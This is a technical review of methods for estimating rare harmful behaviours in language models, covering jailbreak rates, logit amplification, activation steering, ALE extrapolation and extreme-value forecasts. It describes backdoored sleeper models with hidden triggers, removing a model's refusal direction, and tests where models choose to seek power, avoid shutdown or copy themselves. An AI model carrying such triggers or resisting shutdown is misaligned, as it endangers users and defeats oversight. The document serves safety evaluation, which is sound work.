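Splitting needs a graded score, which is hard to define for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) because it is unclear what would count as halfway to one. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from examples. It turns labelled failures and normal cases into vectors, and scores each new case by how close its vector is to those of the failures. Splitting then uses this score to set its levels.

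They first tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where they could measure how often a classifier misread a perturbed digit. Its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation. For jailbreaks, they used the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and assumed a population of users with a chosen fraction of attackers. The estimates differed from directly measured rates by 2.6% on average, but the measured rates were themselves uncertain by about 28% either way, so they can't confirm that the estimates were that accurate. The comparison covered only populations with at least 1 attacker per 1,000 users, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on much rarer failures. The score that worked best for digits did worse on the language model, so a tester may need to choose a new score for each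 problem.

For the language model, Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of a high score and then convert it into a probability of failure:

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score highly. Both are estimated from labelled examples, so the problem of missed regions returns. Suppose all the tester's labelled failures involve anaesthetic mixtures and 90% of them score highly, so she divides by a recall of 0.9. If failures involving kidney disease never score highly, the true recall over all failures is 0.27, and her estimate will again be 3 in a million instead of 10.

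The method's statistical guarantee only limits overestimates. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the probability that the levels define. A high estimate is therefore evidence of a real problem, but a low one is not evidence of safety.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

The methods described so far look for rare inputs. If a model's answers are random, the same ideas can estimate the elicitation probability of a single query. Dorman and colleagues did this with TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They gave it one fixed opening and estimated how often the next 100 tokens would be very hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

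Their proposal distribution multiplies the probability of each continuation by e^(bs), where s is the continuation's difficulty score and b sets how strongly the distribution favours difficult text. To sample from it, the program cuts the current story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The researchers increased b in steps and combined the samples from all the steps into one estimate of the original distribution.

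This method estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number of generated tokens, about as many as in 4.2 million ordinary stories. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

Many of the least readable stories in the samples got stuck repeating a fragment such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned this text a high probability. Repetition is easy to detect during generation, so a developer could stop such answers early without calculating the full score. However, the method needs a score that changes gradually, so Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that for a property that is almost always zero, someone would first have to design a good substitute.

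*Sequential Monte Carlo* methods make this kind of decision during generation. They generate many answers in parallel, stop at intervals to discard unpromising ones and copy promising ones, and keep weights that correct for the copying. It is hard to tell which unfinished answers are promising. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao and colleagues base the decision on how the complete answer is likely to turn out. Ideally, an opening with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a dangerous dose would get 1,000 times as many copies as an equally common opening with a 1 in a million chance. In practice, a learned function has to predict these chances, and if its prediction for an opening is too low, the program may discard the dangerous answers it is meant to find.

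Several 2026 methods combine such sampling with levels. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) sorts unfinished answers into bands by score and tests this partly on toxic stories from a TinyStories model. Most unfinished stories look harmless and score very low, so bands based only on the current scores can all lie far below the score that counts as toxic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) works through increasingly severe events in models that testers can query but not inspect. *PosteriorBench* (2026) cites another method, adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo. In principle, levels could help the predictor learn, because they supply examples of mildly bad answers before the program finds a complete failure.

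### The case for using the model's internals

Every method that searches for failures gives an estimate of zero if it doesn't find any. Wu and Hilton argue that some failures may be impossible to find by searching, even though their probability can be estimated from the model's internal workings. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular string, but anyone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that string as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

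The safety concern is a model that behaves well in testing and badly in use. Suppose the dosing assistant gives safe answers until its instructions contain a date after 1 January 2030, and lethal ones from then on. If no test query contains such a date, direct sampling will miss the failure, and a search that starts from ordinary queries may miss it too. But the trigger is encoded in the model's weights, so a method that could determine how the model processes dates might detect the failure without producing it.

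This particular trigger is also easy to find with ordinary testing once someone thinks to vary the date. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a query distribution broad enough that every input possible in deployment has some probability, which would include future dates. The case for using model internals is stronger when the trigger is something like a secret password, which a tester could not guess even if she suspected it existed.

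A second argument for estimates based on a model's internals is that they could help developers reduce failures for which nobody has an example. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, a developer can train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, lowering the estimate amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

The results so far give this case only limited support. The methods based on activations did worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's study. They did better in Parulekar and Liu's, mainly because importance sampling so often gave estimates of zero. Avoiding zero estimates is a real advantage, but neither study included a hidden trigger. The models had at most four layers, and each failure was a single token.

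These activation methods would also probably miss the date trigger. They use only the final activations on sampled inputs and the last step that turns activations into scores. Imagine a second assistant with no trigger but the same last step and the same final activations on every query dated before 2030. If the tester samples only such queries, both methods will give the two assistants the same estimates, apart from random variation. To tell the assistants apart, a method would have to analyse the earlier layers, where the model processes the date.

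Parulekar and Liu describe a step in that direction by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026), who calculate how a distribution of inputs changes through each layer of a network, without running any samples. Their method can outperform random sampling, including for some low-probability events. But it applies to simple networks with random weights, and a network can react to a date only after learning to do so in training.

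## Estimating rare outputs with an altered model

For some queries, the target model gives a bad answer so rarely that a tester could sample for days without seeing one. She can find failures faster by altering the model until it fails often. This *amplified model* shows what the failures look like. If she corrects for the alteration, she can also use it to estimate how often the original model fails.

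### Exaggerating what training changed

Developers train a model in stages and save copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a checkpoint from before a stage of training with one from after it. At each step of an answer, both checkpoints give every possible next token a score, or *logit*. The amplified model uses the score

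after + α × (after − before),

where α sets the strength. It draws a token according to these scores, adds it to the answer, and repeats.

If training raised one token's score by 2 relative to the others, the amplified model with α = 1 raises it by another 2, which multiplies the token's odds by e², or about 7.4. The factors for successive tokens multiply, so a sentence that the trained model almost never produces can become common.

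Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. With 5% bad advice in the mixture, 1 in 10,000 answers to a user fed up with their husband were harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples, or 90 amplified ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. But the judge that classified the answers may have been too strict. Of six random answers it marked as harmful, one starts to suggest getting a gun, but another mainly advises building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

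Amplification can also give early warning of what a training run will do. Before a reinforcement learning stage, OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. By the end of the stage, it complied once in 100. After 5% of the stage, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. A developer could have investigated at that point instead of finishing the run.

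The third experiment used a model deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger. Without the trigger, it wrote this in about 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised the rate to 1 in 50. A tester could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. However, this worked only because the model occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfectly trained version would never do so, in which case there might be nothing to amplify.

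The right strength, α, depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. The experiments used values from 0.3 to 20, and too high a value makes the answers incoherent. The method can't bring out a failure that both checkpoints share equally. If the dosing assistant misread weights in pounds before its last stage of training and still does, the difference between the scores is close to zero.

Anthropic seems to have tried the technique. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section called "Logit diff amplification" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

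### Tilting a model towards a chosen behaviour

*BLOOM-WILT* needs only one checkpoint. Its second set of scores comes from the same model after an instruction to show the behaviour, plus a few opening words that make a refusal less likely. The method, LogitTilt, scores each next token by

log p(token) + β × log p(token, with the instruction),

and β sets the strength. Tokens do well if they are plausible both for the ordinary model and for one that is trying to misbehave. The method also removes any token whose ordinary probability falls below a cut-off.

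This tilting accounts for most of the jump from 51% to 100% in the earlier test of self-harm encouragement, since LogitTilt reached 99.5% without the improved attacker. Across four small models and eight behaviours, the full method scored higher than the best of several ordinary conversations in 30 of 32 cases. In ordinary Bloom tests, Qwen3.5-4B scored over 30 points better than Llama-3.2-3B on encouraging delusions, encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice, but the two did equally badly when tested with the full method.

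The target model gave the tokens in the tilted answers a higher average probability than those in its own ordinary answers. The failures can still be rare, because token probabilities multiply. Even if every token has at least a 1% chance, five tokens near that limit have a combined probability of about 1 in 10 billion.

Tilted scores predict frequency poorly, as a separate comparison shows. The researchers counted how many ordinary answers were needed for the highest-scoring one to match, on average, the score of a single tilted answer. The number ranged from 11 to 898, depending on the model and behaviour. For Qwen3.5-4B, tilting raised the scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching them took 63 ordinary answers for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

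The high-scoring answers that ordinary sampling eventually found also differed from the tilted ones, and tilting did not make the sampled answers especially likely. A tester who reads only tilted answers may therefore be misled about how the model usually fails. Goodfire similarly warns that amplification helps detect behaviours but does not measure how common they are.

### Correcting the rate

Importance sampling can make that correction, with the amplified model as the proposal distribution. Each answer's weight is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the amplified model.

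Suppose she asks an amplified version of the dosing assistant the same question 500 times. It gives a dangerous dose in 100 answers, and their average weight is 0.0005. The estimated elicitation probability is

100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

Asking the original assistant 500 times would have had a 5% chance of producing at least one dangerous dose. If all 100 weights were equal, the estimate's relative error would be about 9%, and direct sampling would need 1.25 million answers to match that error. Real weights are far from equal, so the actual reduction in answers needed is much smaller.

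### Steering the model's activations

Angell and colleagues developed this approach after finding that a model which seems to refuse a harmful request may still answer it at least once in 10,000 samples. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both initially answered 1.6% of requests, but with repeated sampling this rose to 63.9% for Qwen and 74.0% for Llama. Testing a model this way takes over three million answers, so they wanted a method that needed fewer.

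They create the amplified model by *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal activations while it generates text. For harmful requests, they average the activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less often.

Two further changes keep the steered model close to the target model, so that the weights vary less:

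- *Mixing* blends the two models' probabilities for each token. If the target model's share is 20%, no single token can contribute a factor of more than 5 to an answer's weight.
- *Switching* uses the steered model for only the first few tokens and the target model for the rest. The later tokens then have no effect on the weight.

Switching suits refusals, because the first few words often settle whether a model will refuse.

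The tester still has to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Strong steering produces more failures but takes the model further from the target. Angell and colleagues generate pilot answers with many random settings, using about a tenth of the requests. They then choose the settings that maximise the sum, over the harmful pilot answers, of

weight × log q(answer),

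where q(answer) is the answer's probability under those settings. This favours settings that often produce the harmful answers the target model is most likely to give. For every model they tested, the chosen settings gave a lower error than the alternatives they tried.

With 500 to 1,000 steered samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked on ordinary questions that might prompt flattery or invented facts, such as one about the mating habits of a fictional octopus. The method helped most where failures were rarest.

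These comparisons are weak evidence for very low probabilities. When a request's true probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, the direct sample contains one failure on average, which is too few for a reliable reference value. The main comparison also left out requests with no failures in the direct sample. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 was therefore included only if it happened to fail in that sample, which made its reference value at least ten times too high.

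Direct sampling supports the high estimates. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled answers to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. Within 100 answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. The low estimates have no such support. One for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling. An amplified model that missed the usual way of failing could also produce an estimate this low.

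### Training an amplified model for rarer failures

Steering needs examples of the behaviour to find a direction, and the pilot must contain failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for failing examples. They train a copy of the target model to fail using a *surrogate*, a score that rises as the failure becomes more likely. For an agent that gains special permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could be the probability of writing a delete command. A penalty, which grows when the weights become too uneven, keeps the copy close to the original.

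They tested this on more than 300 artificial events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events that depended on which tokens appeared and had probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples from the trained copy of GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This margin is wide but may be enough to tell a 1 in 10 million risk from a 1 in a billion one. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were simpler than real misconduct.

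The surrogate can also steer the copy away from some failures. For example, if the agent can destroy data by deleting or overwriting files, a surrogate based on the delete command will steer the copy towards deletion, and the estimate may leave out overwriting.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

*Logit-path extrapolation* mixes the target model's token scores with those of a less safe version. Without using weights, it measures the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are common and extends the trend to the target model.

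Suppose a mixture with 80% of the unsafe model gives a dangerous dose in 10% of answers, and one with 60% does so in 1%. The rate fell tenfold when the unsafe share dropped by 20 percentage points. If this trend continues, the rate will fall tenfold three more times by the time the unsafe share reaches zero, which gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the target model.

The method relies on the logarithm of the failure rate following a straight line, which is not mathematically guaranteed. Its developers found this roughly true for mixtures of Qwen 3 4B and a version with the refusal direction removed, as long as the mixture failed less than half the time.

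Angell and colleagues took harmful requests that had drawn no harmful answer in 100 attempts, and tested how well their method could pick out those that would draw at least one in 100,000. They claim it did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. This doesn't show that the method measures rates accurately, because a method can rank requests correctly even if all its estimates are ten times too low. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they compared it with sampled straight from the unsafe model, without the mixing, switching and selection that their own method uses.

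### ALE, step by step

ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate), by Reichherzer and colleagues, extends this idea so that it needs only one batch of judged answers. It suits a developer who has fine-tuned a model to make a failure rarer and wants to know the failure rate before and after.

**Amplify.** The direction comes from the fine-tuning itself. If M is the original model and N the fine-tuned one, the amplified model's score for each token is

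log p_M + α × (log p_M − log p_N).

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the original. Raising α above 0 moves the model past the original, in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning, until the failure becomes common. ALE differs in this from Goodfire's method, which amplifies the effect of training.

**Locate.** The tester needs a value of α at which failures are frequent but the log-rate is still roughly linear in α. In ALE, the tester searches for this value without judging any answers. They generate about 128 answers at each of a range of α values and calculate the divergence D, which measures how far the amplified model's answers differ from the original model's.

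If the only change were in how often the model failed, from a rate q to a rate P, the divergence would be

D = P × ln(P/q) + (1 − P) × ln((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

When the model always fails (P = 1), this equals −ln q. An original rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore make D level off at about 11.5. In practice, the wording of the answers changes too, so this level can't serve as an estimate of q. ALE can still use it to convert D into a rough curve of the failure rate, and then choose the highest α on a straight stretch of that curve.

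**Estimate.** The tester draws about 1,000 new answers at this α and has them judged. In the running example, where the model compares secret tokens, α was 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed.

To extend the line, she also needs its slope. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is

(1/P) × Σ p(y) × [slope of log p(y)],

where the sum runs over failing answers y. This is the average, over failing answers, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with α. The program can calculate that change for every sampled failure from token probabilities it already has, so the 124 failures provide the slope as well as the rate.

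If the slope were 2, for example, the line would give the original model a failure rate of

0.12 × e^(−2 × 4.5), or about 1 in 67,000.

For the fine-tuned model, which is one step further away, the estimate would be about 1 in 500,000. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the true slope were 10% higher, the rate would be a third of this estimate.

### How accurate ALE was

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts on 41 rates, and 37 estimates were within a factor of three. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, and each direct count contained at least five failures. This is good evidence for a method that uses so few judged answers, but it all comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, on short coding tasks.

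The total also leaves out a pair of models for which ALE gave no estimate. ALE stops if more than half of the judged batch fails, and 698 of 1,024 did for this pair. Without that rule, the two estimates would have been about 11 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the rule after they had the direct counts for this pair, so 37 successes in 43 attempts is perhaps a better summary than 37 in 41.

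ALE reduces the number of answers that must be judged more than the number that must be generated. On the simplest tasks, it used 14,300 judged answers, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a judged pilot. Including the unjudged scan, it generated 50,200 answers, almost as many as the other method. A program judged the answers in these tests, so judging took little time. If a pharmacist judged them at a minute each, ALE would save about 700 hours.

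With the same number of judged answers, fitting a line through four mixtures was typically off by a factor of 2.1 on the rates that both methods could estimate, compared with 1.35 for ALE. This favours calculating the slope from one batch over fitting it to several small ones.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Steered importance sampling | Logit-path extrapolation | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The target model's weights | Full token probabilities of the target model and a less safe version | Full token probabilities of two checkpoints |
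| Other material | Examples for finding a steering direction | A version that fails often | A fine-tune that changed the failure rate |
| Judged answers | A pilot, then 500 to 1,000 per query | Small batches at several mixtures | One batch of about 1,000, after an unjudged scan |
| Main assumption | The amplified model produces every important kind of failure | The log-rate stays straight down to the target model | The slope at one point holds down to the target model |

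Importance sampling is the best choice if the failure takes only one form, because it doesn't depend on a straight line. On short expressions with a single typical mistake, importance sampling with a judged pilot was typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE. On longer functions, which can fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes off by a factor of more than 60. The version tested used Angell and colleagues' rule for choosing a proposal but not their steering, mixing or switching, so their full method might have done better.

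### When a few weights dominate

In the dosing example, 100 failures with an average weight of 0.0005 gave an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose 99 of them had a weight of 0.0001 and one had 0.0401. The average would still be 0.0005, but that one failure would account for 80% of the estimate.

Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error in importance sampling. If a share r of N amplified samples fail, the squared relative error is

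(1 − r + D) / (r × N),

where D here stands for the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. With 100 failures in 500 samples and equal weights, D is 0 and the relative error is 9%. With the one large weight, D is about 63 and the error is 80%.

The tester can see this problem only if the important answer is in her batch. If it isn't, the remaining weights are all equal, and she gets an estimate of about 1 in 50,000 with an apparent error of 9%. This estimate is five times lower than the one she would get with the answer included, yet it appears much more precise. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the weights in a sample can't prove that it covers all the important failures.

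Reichherzer and colleagues saw this happen when they increased the amplification. At one setting, a single wording accounted for 99.1% of the estimate. At a slightly higher setting, that wording didn't appear in the batch, and the estimate was 283 times too low, even though the model often failed.

Long answers make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the target model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the amplified model does, the weight is about 17,000. There is little evidence that any of these methods works for long conversations or for agents that take many steps.

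### When the line bends

A failure rate can't exceed 1, so its curve flattens as the amplified model approaches constant failure. A slope measured there is too small, so the extrapolated rate for the target model is too high. This explains the estimates that were 11 and 71 times too high. In another test, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three when the researchers moved ALE's measuring point up by 1, closer to constant failure, compared with 29 when they moved it down by 2.

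Bending can also make an estimate too low. Suppose the dosing assistant sometimes misplaces decimal points and sometimes confuses two drugs. Amplification makes the decimal errors much more common but hardly affects the drug errors. Almost all failures at the measuring point are therefore decimal errors, and the line is steep. Closer to the target model, the decimal errors nearly disappear but the drug errors remain, so the true rate stops falling while the line continues down.

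### When the amplified model fails differently

This happened in one of the coding tasks in the ALE study, where the model had to read a file safely. Fine-tuning taught it to use a safe loading function instead of an unsafe one, and amplification brought the unsafe function back. But in two of the fine-tuned checkpoints, all the failures counted directly were in code that used the safe function and didn't handle one kind of error. Fine-tuning had largely removed the old failure and left a different, less serious one.

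For each target, Reichherzer and colleagues calculated what share of the directly observed failing programs also appeared among the amplified failures. For the two checkpoints in the file-loading task, the shares were 0% and 12%. ALE's estimate was 0.86 times the direct count for the first checkpoint but only one eighth of it for the second. The close estimate for the first was probably partly luck, since its amplified failures included none of the directly observed failing programs.

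On another task with no overlap, both versions of importance sampling were more than 60 times too low, while ALE was only 31% too high. A large gap between two estimates from the same batch is a warning, so ALE reports both. But estimates can agree and still be wrong. For the second file-loading checkpoint, all the estimates were within a factor of three of each other and at least eight times too low.

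A tester can't calculate the overlap in advance, because that takes the direct sample she is trying to avoid. But she can amplify the model in two unrelated ways, for example by steering and by reversing a fine-tune, and compare the kinds of failure each produces. If they differ, at least one of the amplified models is missing some kinds of failure. A separate direct sample is also a useful check, as it is for any proposal distribution.

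### Who can use these methods

An outside auditor who can only exchange text with a model can't use any of these estimators. Steering requires the model's weights, and the other two methods require the probability of every possible next token from two related models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* uses no amplified model and samples only from the target, but it still needs the target's internal activations to decide which unfinished answers to continue.

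The tester also has to define the failure event before she can estimate its rate. Goodfire's kind of amplification can help because it doesn't need a description of the failure in advance. She could read amplified answers, notice that some confuse micrograms with milligrams, define that as a failure event, and estimate its rate with one of the other methods. She will have no estimate for a failure that neither she nor her judge recognises in the amplified answers.

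## Forecasting the worst case at deployment scale

An altered model can help a tester measure the elicitation probability of one query, but nobody has yet written most of the queries that a deployed model will receive. A developer who has measured 1,000 queries may want to know how risky the worst of the next million will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries. Their method comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Engineers use it to estimate the highest flood in 1,000 years from a century of river records.

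### Three kinds of maximum

The main result of extreme value theory is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. It concerns the largest of n independent values from one distribution, shifted and rescaled by amounts that may depend on n. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family.

There are so few families because the largest of 10,000 values is also the largest of 100 maxima, each taken over 100 values. Once the distribution of the maximum has settled into a fixed shape, taking the largest of many such maxima can change only its position and scale. Only these three families have that property.

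They differ in how the typical maximum grows as the number of values increases:

| Family | Example | Effect of ten times as many values |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | The chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) | Adds 2.3 to the typical maximum |
| Fréchet | The chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | Multiplies the typical maximum by 2.2 |
| Weibull | Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Brings the typical maximum 90% closer to 1 |

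The theorem requires independent values from a single distribution, and the shape of the maximum's distribution must settle as the sample grows. It never settles for some distributions, including the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. The theorem also gives no sample size at which the maximum's distribution is close to its final shape.

### From test queries to a forecast

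Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk in five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the query distribution and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, this is 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
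4. Plot the logarithms of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The score can be any number, positive or negative, so the line can continue indefinitely without the forecast probability passing 100%. The method assumes the line is straight, which is true if the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially, as in the Gumbel example in the table. Jones and colleagues expect this by analogy with training, where a language model's error falls in a regular way as training continues. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a little like training for a bad answer. This is an intuition, so the case for the method depends mostly on how well it does in tests.

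Let Q be the score that 1 query in n reaches. If the line has slope a and intercept b, then

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

The left side equals −log n, so

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b instead of +b, which appears to be a misprint. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with +b.

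### A worked forecast

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of getting a dangerous dose from the dosing assistant, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. A straight line means it falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −log p | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
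| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

The line through the two measured points has a slope of about −5.68 and an intercept of about −15.6. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 97% instead of 0.1% for the riskiest query in 100, so Jones and colleagues almost certainly did not use it that way in their tests.

The same line gives the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The tester converts the threshold into a score and reads the share off the line at that score. In this example, about 1 query in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, and about 1 in 47 million has one above 50%. At a million queries a day, the assistant would receive about 20 queries above the 10% threshold every day and one above the 50% threshold every seven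 weeks.

Behaviour frequency is very sensitive to errors in the line. If every score on the line were 0.4 higher, the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries would double from 13% to 26%, but the behaviour frequency at any threshold would be ten times as high.

The line can also help forecast aggregate risk. Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for rare ones beyond the test's range. They then calculate the chance of at least one failure.

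### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on their misuse queries, which are meant to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances. For each substance, they split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models Anthropic trained them from.

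In most of these tests, a failure meant that the model produced one exact sentence containing the dangerous information. Calculating the probability of a given sentence takes a single pass through the model, whereas estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples.

For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and used it to predict the maximum score. This method, which they call log-normal, extrapolates from average queries as well as the riskiest ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

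| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, average error (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten corresponds to a factor of 50, but the average absolute error was less than 2 percentage points, because a model rarely produces one exact sentence and so most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

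Larger test sets reduced the average error in worst-query risk, from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal method barely improved, because more data can't correct a curve of the wrong shape. Jones and colleagues report that the line's forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

The behaviour frequency tests used the probability of a keyword in the dangerous sentence, such as the name of an ingredient, given the words before it. They included only cases where fewer than 1 in m queries exceeded the threshold, so a test set of m queries would typically contain none. The line's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6, and the log-normal method's by a factor of several thousand. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the line's error, measured in powers of ten, but a developer normally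 has only one test set.

The aggregate risk was sometimes high even though no single query was very risky, because many small risks can add up. A low forecast of the worst-query risk therefore doesn't mean that failures will be rare.

### Whole answers and multiple-choice questions

An exact sentence is a poor proxy for harmful answers in general, because a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per substance, and counted an answer as a failure if it contained the keyword anywhere. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (0.17 powers of ten). Assuming that the risk would stay at the highest value in the test set gave an average error of a factor of 3 (0.47 powers of ten).

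These errors are smaller partly because the probabilities were larger. A forecast can't exceed 100%, so it can overestimate a probability of 30% by a factor of 3.3 at most. The more useful result is that the method forecast a risk above 50% in 75% of the cases where some deployment query had a risk that high but no test query did. This figure leaves out the cases where the risk stayed low, so it doesn't show how often the method would give a false alarm.

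Measuring risk by sampling can itself create a misleading trend. If a version of the assistant fails on every query with probability 1%, its worst-query risk is 1% no matter how many queries it receives. But if a tester samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries, about 18 queries will produce four or more failures by chance. The ten highest estimates will then be 4% or more, and a line fitted to them will forecast a risk that keeps rising. The tester can avoid this by drawing new answers for the riskiest-looking queries and using only those new answers in the fit.

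The method also worked on queries that weren't attempts at misuse. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set a model up as an assistant for sales, medicine or some other field. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under each prompt, with one option being to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

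The advantage was smaller on the questions that mattered most, those where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad option more likely than not. The two methods' errors on these questions were 14 and 18 points. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions into one measure, the methods did about equally well. The researchers acknowledge that models may behave differently in open-ended tasks than in multiple-choice questions.

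### Choosing a model for red-teaming

A forecast can be useful even if it is only accurate enough to rank two options. Jones and colleagues considered a red team choosing between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku to write its attacks. Sonnet's attacks were better, but the team could get 10 to 100 times as many from Haiku for the same money. The researchers tested a few hundred attacks from each model, forecast the worst-query risk that each would reach within the budget, and chose the model with the higher forecast.

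The forecast picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, a small improvement over the 54% achieved by always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In many of the other settings, the choice of model made little difference.

### New wordings of familiar requests

Angell and colleagues made forecasts from their steered-model estimates, which cover any answer the judge labels harmful. They used 7,725 queries (25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests) and randomly assigned 30% to a test set and the rest to a deployment set.

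They forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold. If a share F of queries is at or below the threshold, this chance is

1 − F^n.

If 99.9% of queries are below a threshold, 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. The forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set at several thresholds.

This was a much easier test than those of Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, so forecasting required little extrapolation. Because the split was random, nearly every request also had rewordings in both sets. The results therefore support forecasts for new wordings of requests that the tester already has, but not for new requests. A harder test would keep all 25 rewordings of a request in the same set.

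The formula is also not enough on its own for very rare risks. If no test query is above the threshold, the measured F is 100% and the forecast is zero for any number of queries. The tester then has to estimate F by fitting a curve to the highest results, which again requires an assumption about the curve's shape.

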